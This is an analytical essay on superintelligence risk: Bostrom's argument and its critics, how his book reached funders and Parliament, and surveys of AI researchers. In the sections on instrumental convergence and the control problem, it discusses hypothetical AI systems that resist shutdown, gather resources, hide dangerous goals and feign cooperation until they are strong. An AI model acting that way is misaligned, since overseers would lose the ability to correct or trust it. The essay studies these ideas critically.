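# Attitudes toward superintelligence risk and how the idea spread

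## What superintelligence risk means and what counts as an attitude to it

Superintelligence risk is the possibility that a machine far more capable than people could end humanity or permanently take control of its future. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) recounts that Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines might outthink people and leave them "greatly humbled", and that I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which soon found admirers among technology executives. In 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters now ask national samples about versions of the claim, and researchers test in experiments whether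 reading about it changes people's minds. What they measure depends on which version of the claim they use and on what a person must think or feel to count as concerned.

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly all fields. Calculators and chess programs, which have long beaten people at single tasks, do not qualify. Bostrom's own definition, which he concedes is vague, covers "intellects" of any kind. His book also considers enhanced human brains and networks of people and machines, but concludes that AI is the most likely route to superintelligence.

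An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually rebuild, but its definition can cover a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) surveys rival versions, including some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. A poll question about "extinction" covers only part of the concept, since it leaves out permanent losses that people would survive.

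### Bostrom's argument in four steps

**Machines may surpass people.** In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes human dominance to brains rather than muscles or teeth. Digital minds would have advantages over brains because their owners could copy them, edit them and add memory. In his later book of the same title, Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence (I) grows as effort, or "optimization power" (O), divided by difficulty, or "recalcitrance" (R): dI/dt = O/R. Once a system can do AI research, its own ability adds to O. If O then rises in proportion to I while R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

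Critics attacked this step early. Wilks calls the equation decorative. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects that it treats intelligence as a single quantity with no practical ceiling. He argues that a machine running ten times as fast can do only what a slower one could do in ten times the time. Brundage (2015) reports further doubts in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review of the book. The economist Robin Hanson held that innovation is spread too widely for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that complexity might limit machines as it limits people. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning of the danger.

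**High ability is compatible with almost any goal.** Bostrom (2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He describes intelligence and final goals as independent axes on a graph, where nearly every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and still have counting the grains of sand on an island as its only final goal. The thesis is about what is logically possible, and by itself implies nothing about which goals engineers will actually produce. Davis replies that a machine able to manipulate people must understand their morality, and he sees no technical difficulty in getting a machine that understands morality to comply with it. Bostrom's position depends on separating understanding from compliance, since a machine might know exactly what people approve of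 but have no goal that gives it a reason to comply.

**Most goals give an AI system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown.** This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom lists five aims that would help an agent achieve almost any goal: surviving, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and gaining resources. A system built to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers and wasn't switched off. Even a system built to make just 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check that it had made 32. Neither system has to be malicious. Bostrom adds that an agent may gain little by expanding if it lacks the technology to do so easily or faces rivals of similar strength.

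*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), the newest philosophical objection to this step, separates three claims that defenders tend to conflate: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents would therefore seek power, and that they would seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third supports a catastrophe, and it is far harder to establish. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. He also asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give every living person tumours if its only goal were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The exchange is decent evidence that language models understand ordinary morality, but weak evidence about how a much stronger system would act. Thorstad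 himself grants that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them.

So people must work out how to control a superintelligence before one exists, which is known as the control problem. Brundage compares a superintelligence to a genie that grants what its owner asked for instead of what the owner meant. Told to keep people safe and happy, it might seal them in concrete coffins on a heroin drip, an example he takes from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong. Engineers could limit what the system is able to do, or they could shape what it aims at. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, Bostrom thinks limits are unreliable because a superintelligence would probably find ways around them that its keepers had never considered. Engineers would therefore have to give it the right values. Good behaviour would not prove that they had succeeded,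 since a system that is still weak has every reason to cooperate until it is strong. This makes the problem urgent even if superintelligence is decades away. Davis is unpersuaded and proposes sealing an off switch inside the machine, where the machine could not reach it.

Davis also observes that Bostrom does not commit to a date or a probability, although Davis reads his tone as implying at least even odds. A reader can therefore accept each step as a serious possibility and still think the catastrophe unlikely.

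### In what sense the argument is speculative

In 2014, Bostrom used definitions, analogies and expert guesses to reason about the behaviour of superintelligent systems, which did not exist. He wrote in his preface that he expected to have made many mistakes. Wilks found the result closer to science fiction than to an analysis of real AI. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further. He argues that claims without testable hypotheses resemble religion more than science, and that the case for superintelligence risk is contradictory because it involves a machine clever enough to destroy the world but dim enough to follow a rule blindly. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument down into premises. The orthogonality thesis is one answer to the charge of contradiction, but the complaint about testing is harder to answer.

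The fullest criticism of this style of reasoning is Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007), which predates the book and is about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Nordmann describes sentences that open with a mere possibility ("if we could ever conquer ageing") and close with a demand on the present (anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder), with the "if" dropped along the way. He adds that ethical concern is a scarce resource, so attention to incredible futures leaves less for developments already under way.

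Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, replies that speculation is a "red herring" and that attention should depend on how much value is at stake. On this view, banning speculation would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. Others argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that work on mind-reading implants takes time away from treatments that can already alter a patient's moods.

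The criticism about skipping the "if" doesn't fit Bostrom well, since he spends several chapters on whether and how superintelligence might arise. Even Davis thought the opening chapters were the best survey of the subject he had seen. The criticism about scarce attention is stronger. Whether it is right depends on how likely the danger is and what preparing for it would displace, and no general rule about speculation can settle those questions.

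### Five things people call concern

Nordmann and Rip note that social scientists sometimes present the public with dramatic futures to get interesting answers, which can make the hypothetical look like something already happening. A person who tells an interviewer "yes, I'm concerned" may have formed the view a few seconds earlier. That answer can also cover at least five states: having heard of the claim, thinking it possible, giving it a probability, worrying about it, and ranking it above other issues.

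Take an invented respondent, Ruth, who is 52 and runs a hospital's appointments office.

| Sense of "concern" | What an interviewer might ask | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard the claim that AI could wipe out humanity? | Yes, on the radio |
| Possibility | Could that ever happen? | Yes |
| Probability | How likely is it by 2100? | 2% |
| Worry | How worried are you about it? | Somewhat |
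| Priority | Where does it rank among these eight issues? | Eighth |

A newspaper could truthfully count Ruth among the worried public or among the people who rank AI last. Her answers are consistent, since she may believe that the government can do a lot about waiting lists and very little about superintelligence. Her answers can also change independently. A frightening film might move her from "somewhat" to "very" worried without changing her answer of 2%.

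Researchers have terms for parts of this. Risk perception is how likely and how severe a person judges a danger to be. Ruth's 2% covers only the likelihood. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks against other issues. If an interviewer asks Ruth what troubles her and she talks for ten minutes without mentioning AI, the issue has low salience for her, whatever she says when the interviewer brings it up.

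People who follow the debate use "P(doom)" to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, depending on the speaker, and that there is no standard method for estimating the probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites figures ranging from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun). Different meanings of "doom" might explain a little of that gap, though surely not most of it.

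Field's own survey of 111 AI experts shows the senses of concern coming apart in real respondents. In the survey 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Awareness followed a different pattern again: 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had done no more than hear of it. (The paper's abstract states that only 21% had heard of the term, which does not square with its own table.)

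### How to tell whether a text changed anyone's mind

The experts in Field's survey who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the argument may produce concern, or people who already worry about AI may read about it or take jobs in the field. The second explanation is an example of self-selection, the bias that arises when people enter a study, or one of the groups it compares, because of their own interests or views. Self-selection also makes a simple comparison between people who have and haven't read *Superintelligence* unreliable, because few people pick up such a book at random.

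Asking people the same questions before and after they read a text helps, but other events in between can also change their answers. Suppose a lecturer had polled a class in October 2022, taught Bostrom's book for a term and polled the class again in January. ChatGPT appeared that November and changed how even experts saw the pace of progress, so the lecturer might have credited the book with a change caused by the news. Separating the effect of the text from that of other events requires a comparison group of similar people who answer the same questions at the same times but don't read the text. If agreement rises from 3.0 to 3.6 on a five-point scale among readers, and from 3.0 to 3.4 in the comparison group, the text accounts for 0.2 points of the readers' rise. Random assignment makes the groups similar, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

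Field built such a comparison into the survey. Software assigned each expert one of four passages: a summary of the case by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that doesn't mention existential risk. Everyone rated nine statements before and after reading. The 111 experts were split into groups averaging fewer than 30 people, so only a fairly large effect could be distinguished from chance.

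Random assignment does not remove demand effects, in which people change their answers to match what they think the researcher or speaker wants. Someone who has just read a gripping account of runaway AI and then sees the same nine statements again can easily guess how their answers are expected to change. Readers of the magazine article get no such hint, so part of any difference between the groups could come from people trying to give the expected answer. Random assignment also does not correct for how people entered the study. Field wrote to 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, while most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Even a fair comparison among those who answered may mislead about the roughly 980 who did not.

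## How Bostrom's book reached readers, funders and officials

Most of the argument in *Superintelligence* was older than the book. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, set out its core in 1965. He argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. Khatchadourian (2015) recounts in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, that other computing pioneers had considered the problem and disagreed about it. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, held that complete obedience and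 complete intelligence do not go together. Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, accepted that people must keep a computer's goals in tune with their own but was not convinced this would be hard.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued in a 1993 essay that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive within thirty years and end the human era. He popularised the word "singularity" for that moment. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* magazine in 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that researchers should give up the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks it would be a tragedy if people never built superintelligence, but wants them to learn how to control it first.

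Eliezer Yudkowsky was the writer who came closest to the book's argument. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and wrote at length about how to make a powerful AI "friendly". He and Bostrom both belonged to the Extropians, a 1990s online discussion group whose members hoped that technology would abolish disease and perhaps death. Bostrom joined in 1996 as a graduate student, and most readers of his first paper on superintelligence had similar hopes. His book draws on Yudkowsky's ideas. Brundage credits Yudkowsky with the suggestion that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, and Wilks credits him with one of Bostrom's proposals for giving a machine good values.

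### What the book added

Bostrom's book began as the AI chapter of a larger book about existential risks, which also had chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter outgrew the others, so he moved it into a separate file, and Oxford University Press published the resulting book in 2014. By then Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded there in 2005 with money from the futurist James Martin. He told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that serious academics avoided it because they did not want to look like cranks themselves.

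The book also put the whole case in one place. Brundage notes that anyone interested in the long-term risks of AI previously had to rely on conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists. He found Bostrom's treatment clearer, more rigorous and more complete than any of them. Khatchadourian credits Bostrom less for originality than for bringing the discipline of analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus of ideas".

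Holden Karnofsky had known MIRI's arguments since 2007. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that recommends grants, chiefly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account from 2016, Karnofsky recalls skimming Bostrom's book before it came out. Its message seemed to him very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book because they had paid MIRI so little attention, and its success greatly surprised him.

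If the message had hardly changed, then the publisher, the Oxford post and the better prose probably explain some of the difference in reception. But the book also came out at a different time. From about 2010, deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, had produced rapid gains in recognising speech and images. In 2013 the London company DeepMind described a system that taught itself to play old Atari video games, and Google bought the company shortly afterwards, reportedly for half a billion dollars. Nobody can test how Bostrom's book would have been received in 2014 without deep learning, or how a self-published book by Yudkowsky would have been received with it, so how much each factor contributed is a matter of judgement.

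### How reviewers judged it

The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit treated the book as important, and its admirers compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides. In an August 2015 review in the journal *Futures*, Brundage credited Bostrom with demolishing the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore the risks of advanced AI for now. He also complained that newspaper columnists kept rebutting Bostrom's famous supporters by listing things that current AI could not do. He thought this missed the point because, although highly intelligent AI may be decades away or more, keeping it safe is a large enough challenge to justify serious research now.

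Brundage was less impressed by the closing chapters on what society should do. The book offers officials few policies. Bostrom proposes that governments and researchers slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with but difficult to apply, since Bostrom offers little help in telling the two apart or in changing the pace of either. Bostrom also wants rival AI projects to collaborate but does not explain how competing companies could be persuaded to invest in one another.

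Wilks, an AI researcher, gave his much harsher assessment in a 2019 public lecture at Gresham College in London. He advised anyone who reads a frightening article about AI to ask first whether its author has hands-on experience of the technology. He pointed out that Joseph Weizenbaum, who warned the public about the chatbot ELIZA, had at least built it himself. Wilks also asked Bostrom why a machine that can override its programming would keep one fixed goal, why only one superintelligence would emerge when several might cooperate, and where its hostile values would come from.

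Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a reply to the first and last of these, since it implies that a machine has reason to keep its present goals and does not assume that the machine is hostile. The question about cooperation is harder to answer and is close to Hanson's doubt that a single project would get ahead.

Wilks also complained that Bostrom imagines AI as a reasoner with goals, although the field had moved on to big data and machine learning. The same shift had made Karnofsky more worried, because he thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, was a quicker way to build an "agent" that pursues goals than a "tool" that only answers questions.

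### Endorsements and audience figures

In early August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *The Economist* reported on the book on 9 August. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended it, and told an audience in China that he could not see how people failed to recognise such a huge challenge. Bostrom gave a TED talk in March 2015 and an interview to the BBC's *HARDtalk* that September, and the *New Yorker* ran its profile on 23 November. The University of Oxford news item *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'* puts the profile at 12,000 words and describes spreading the word as "an important aim" of Bostrom's institute, so the publicity was partly deliberate.

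The fullest account of the book's effects is the University of Oxford's *AI*, an impact case study for the UK's 2021 research assessment. British universities submit such case studies to claim credit for changes their research made outside academia, and the scores affect how much public money they receive. Oxford reports that the book had sold over 250,000 copies, been translated into 31 languages, and "reached over 7,000,000 people".

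The 7 million figure matches the combined view count of the TED talk, which by October 2020 had over 4.8 million views on TED's own site and over 2.2 million on YouTube. That is a very large audience for a philosopher's talk, but it doesn't show how many people read his long and difficult book. The count also includes repeat views and may include people who left after a minute.

The sales figure is a better measure of interest in the book, although many people buy books they never finish. Even if every copy sold worldwide had gone to a different adult in the UK, fewer than 1 in 200 of the country's roughly 53 million adults would own one. Any large effect on national opinion must therefore have come through people who heard the argument second-hand, from journalists, celebrities, films or friends, and sales figures don't measure that.

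Oxford claims that the book "motivated parts of the public to change its thinking". Its evidence is that dozens of people said so publicly, many on social media. One wrote that the book made them want to change fields and work on the control problem. The novelist Jude Mace credited it with starting the interest that led to her book *The Seed of the Violet Tree*.

There is no reason to doubt these people, and their testimonials show that the book affected some readers, but not how many. Readers strongly affected by a book are more likely to post about it than those who weren't, and a university gathering evidence of impact has no reason to collect accounts from unaffected readers. Even a hundred testimonials would amount to one for every 2,500 copies sold. Nobody asked a sample of readers for their views before and after reading the book, and there was no comparison group.

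### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation with ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held a closed conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Bostrom spoke there and Musk attended. Many prominent AI researchers then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". On 15 January the institute announced that Musk would give $10 million for such research.

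Musk made his gift five months after his tweet in August. Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to linking the two when he writes that Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned of superintelligence "since the appearance of Bostrom's book", and then turns to the donation. Musk himself gave another reason. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them. He was also an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, as CSER (2015) noted in its announcement, so Bostrom's book was not his only contact with the subject.

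The book may still have mattered, since Musk had recommended it publicly and it may be part of the reason he went to Puerto Rico. But he said he gave the money because of the researchers' letter, and his stated reason is better evidence than the order of events. Oxford's case study does not mention the gift, though the university had good reason to credit it to the book.

Some of Musk's $10 million went to Bostrom's own institute. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the Future of Life Institute planned to fund 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, and set aside $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced this as a £1 million grant to Bostrom's institute and its counterpart in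 Cambridge. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom's institute was also helping to evaluate proposals for Musk's programme. The programme covered much more than superintelligence, as the weapons study suggests, so the full $10 million is not a measure of concern about extinction.

### Why Open Philanthropy changed its mind

Open Philanthropy's decision to fund work on AI risk is the best-documented case of the book influencing a decision. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says that he went from being sceptical of funding this work to advocating it, and that his change of mind was a major factor in the organisation's decision. He explains why he changed his mind in a longer account.

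When Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments, in 2007, he found them fascinating but felt unqualified to judge them, so he looked at who else believed them. Few people with relevant expertise did, and many others thought the ideas "wacky". He concluded that the experts probably had good objections and weren't bothering to state them. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, in which he guessed that the missing objection was that people could build a tool, an AI that only gives advice, and avoid the danger of an agent, an AI that acts.

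That view began to weaken in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risk or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In January 2014 Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation. That June he wrote that his current guess was that the field was neglecting something worth doing, and that he hoped to make it a priority if so.

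The "most dramatic update" to Karnofsky's views, he writes in the longer account, "came from the publication of Superintelligence and the general reaction to it". Public figures praised the book. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and none that he saw from AI researchers relied on his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The objections that he had assumed for seven years to exist did not turn up. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference settled the matter for him.

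Karnofsky already knew the argument, and he changed his mind because of the reaction to Bostrom's book rather than its better prose. He had treated experts' silence as evidence against the argument, and the book ended that silence. His case can't represent ordinary readers, because someone who first met the argument in the book would have been in a different position.

He lists other causes too. He had learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, MIRI had improved as an organisation, and he had come to think better of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good and had taken AI risk seriously early on. He worried that the book had suddenly drawn so much attention and money to AI risk that the field might no longer need a new funder. Further research during 2015 reassured him, and by 2016 he was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity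 for philanthropy.

Karnofsky's account is much better evidence than the testimonials. He took part in the decision, had argued the opposite in public in 2012, and wrote within two years of changing his mind. His account is also specific, and some of it conflicts with the simple story that Oxford wanted to tell. Still, people can misremember why they changed their minds, and he did not record how much each cause mattered at the time.

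The University of Oxford puts a figure on this link: Open Philanthropy had committed $114,813,767 since 2015 to projects on the potential risks of advanced AI. The university adds, accurately, that Karnofsky named the book as one of his reasons. It also quotes an email from a programme officer who called Bostrom's institute an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner", although Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the institute by then and was hardly a neutral judge. The sum is what Open Philanthropy committed in total, and how much of it depended on the book is unknown. The investigation had begun before publication and was already leaning towards action, so Open Philanthropy might well have funded the field anyway, perhaps later or on a smaller scale. (The organisation now goes by the name Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky works at the AI company Anthropic.)

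### Evidence to Parliament

Bostrom had access to Parliament before the book had much time to help him gain it. He gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on digital skills on 22 July 2014, the summer the book came out, according to the UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2015). In its case study, Oxford claims influence on three later inquiries but does not mention this appearance.

The first was an inquiry into robotics and AI by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, gave evidence. Oxford dates his appearance to 24 March 2016, but the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) is dated 24 May. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's summary, he urged the government to take a global view and not to base its actions on an unstated assumption that AI has a clear upper limit. This is a cautious version of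 the concern about superintelligence. In October the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to set principles for AI and advise on any regulation needed to limit its progress. Oxford says the testimony "informed" this recommendation.

Bostrom's argument may have influenced the committee, but the committee heard from many people and had other main concerns. The Oxford Martin School (2016), the parent body of Bostrom's institute, reported that the committee had stressed transparency, accountability and the avoidance of bias. Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) reports that Tania Mathias, the interim chair, introduced the findings by saying that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the machines in *Star Wars*, and that current systems had narrow and specific roles. This suggests that Bostrom's argument had not alarmed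 the committee.

The second was a House of Lords inquiry on AI. Bostrom appeared at its first public session on 10 October 2017, beside the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. Oxford credits his testimony and his institute's written evidence with two recommendations. One was for more funded PhD places in AI, and the other was that applicants for AI research grants should show that they understand how others might misuse their work. The grant recommendation is about danger, though not about superintelligence. More PhD places would produce more AI researchers, which would be an odd effect for a book about the risk of building AI too soon. In a separate University of Oxford account of the session, another witness says the committee called him because of his written evidence, so a well-known book was not the only way to be invited.

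The third claim is even weaker. In October 2017 an all-party group on AI, an informal body of interested members of both Houses, quoted the political scientist Allan Dafoe on the need to treat AI as both a national and an international issue. Dafoe later led a research centre at Bostrom's institute, but according to Oxford's staff list, the university did not employ him until September 2018.

Members of Parliament heard the long-term argument directly at least once. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* records a July 2017 meeting on how to make AI safe for humans, chaired by the astronomer Martin Rees. Bostrom and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, spoke at it. The meeting is evidence only that people listened, and the case study does not cite it.

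### Contact and influence

Many of the same people appear on several of these routes. Rees had co-founded the Cambridge centre that Musk advised, and that centre shared the 2015 grant with Bostrom's institute. Bostrom sat on the science advisory board of the Future of Life Institute (Conn 2015, *From The New Yorker*). Brundage was at Arizona State University when he wrote his friendly review of the book, and he joined Bostrom's institute in July 2016, less than a year after the review came out. None of this is improper, and new fields often begin with a small group of people who know one another. But because of these ties, an endorsement, a grant and an invitation to testify are not three independent signs that the book was persuading outsiders.

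The publication dates, endorsements, grants and parliamentary appearances are all on record, apart from the error over March and May. There is also a record of the book influencing one important decision, Karnofsky's, though its reception influenced him as much as its argument did. It is reasonable to guess that the book led to Musk's donation, but his own explanation does not support this. The evidence that it influenced the parliamentary recommendations is mainly Oxford's own account. Sales and video views show that the argument reached many members of the public, but any conclusion about whether it changed their beliefs is an inference from a few dozen volunteers.

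## How AI researchers received the argument and what surveys of them show

Karnofsky had waited years for AI researchers to state their objections. In February 2016, Bostrom presented the argument to a large audience of them at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix, Arizona. Conitzer, an AI researcher who held one of the Musk-funded grants, attended and thought Bostrom was the most controversial speaker in recent memory. Some colleagues complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve. Others urged an open mind, but Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas.

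The critics mostly attacked Bostrom's method. On a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew supportive laughs by calling it blissfully devoid of data, though he granted that the problem allowed for none. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said it was as if biologists had learned the structure of DNA and turned at once to all the ways of abusing it. Conitzer liked the comparison but thought it suggested both that some present fears will turn out to be unfounded and that nobody has yet thought of some of the real dangers.

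Conitzer attributes the cool reception to the field's history. In the 1950s, early programs did things that few people had expected, and researchers promised far more. Methods that worked on toy problems then failed on real ones, and funders withdrew in what became known as an "AI winter". The cycle repeated, and researchers learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. Some stopped calling their work AI. They had also seen programs beat chess champions with techniques that were of little use for other problems, so they took a new success mainly as a sign that the hard problems lay elsewhere.

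This history explains why researchers were wary, but it doesn't show that they were right. Conitzer pointed out that most of the field had dismissed the work that led to deep learning. He could only guess how common each reaction was, and assumed that most of his colleagues "shrugged and continued with their research".

### Two early polls

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom had already sent a survey in 2012 and 2013 to 549 people in four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of meetings on human-level AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

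Müller and Bostrom also asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average was 24% among people from the meetings on human-level AI and 8% among the 29 highly cited authors who replied. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI probably take the subject more seriously than most researchers do, so the overall figure depended heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited. They collected the answers before *Superintelligence* came out, so the poll cannot show any effect of the book.

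Etzioni ran his own poll after the Phoenix conference. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 AAAI fellows, a group of senior researchers, and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

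But he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in 2060 and thought it would probably kill everyone would have ticked "more than 25 years". Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made much the same objection in the magazine that November. With a response rate of 41%, the poll is decent evidence that leading researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was a long way off.

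### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a small research organisation in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers directly about danger in four surveys, all led by Katja Grace. In 2016 her team wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people answered, about a fifth. In 2022 the team received 738 answers. In October 2023 it widened the pool to six conferences and journals, wrote to around 20,000 authors, offered payment and received 2,778 answers (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results.

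Almost everyone in the 2023 survey estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, and each person then received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The wordings below are shortened, and "disempowerment" stands for "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What researchers estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such AI exists | about 2,700 | 5% | 9% |
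| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes human extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In every row the mean is well above the median. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, the same as for the general question on future AI advances. If the most worried researcher had said 40% instead of 80%, the mean would be 11.8% and the median would still be 5%. Nobody can answer less than zero, so very low answers cannot balance very high ones. The median is closer to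 what a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't show the minority who think catastrophe quite likely.

The third row is the strangest, because researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI in general. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Researchers were randomly assigned a wording, so the wording itself most likely explains the difference. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The low mean in the first row may also come from the question's format, which required people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

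Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116. The two ideas are so similar that a 69-year gap is hard to defend. A researcher's "5%" is therefore a rough answer to one particular question, and slightly different wording might have produced another number.

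### Who answered

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) received no reply from most of the researchers invited in 2023. One reader objected that researchers who saw little danger in AI may never have opened the survey, which would leave worried researchers overrepresented.

Grace replies at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Her best evidence comes from people who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the overall figure would have been the same without activists.

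This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it makes the figure less convincing as expert judgement. If people who can barely remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the median reflects little specialised knowledge. Grace more or less accepts this, calling the forecasts rough and often inconsistent. She argues that their value is in refuting the belief that nobody working in AI is worried.

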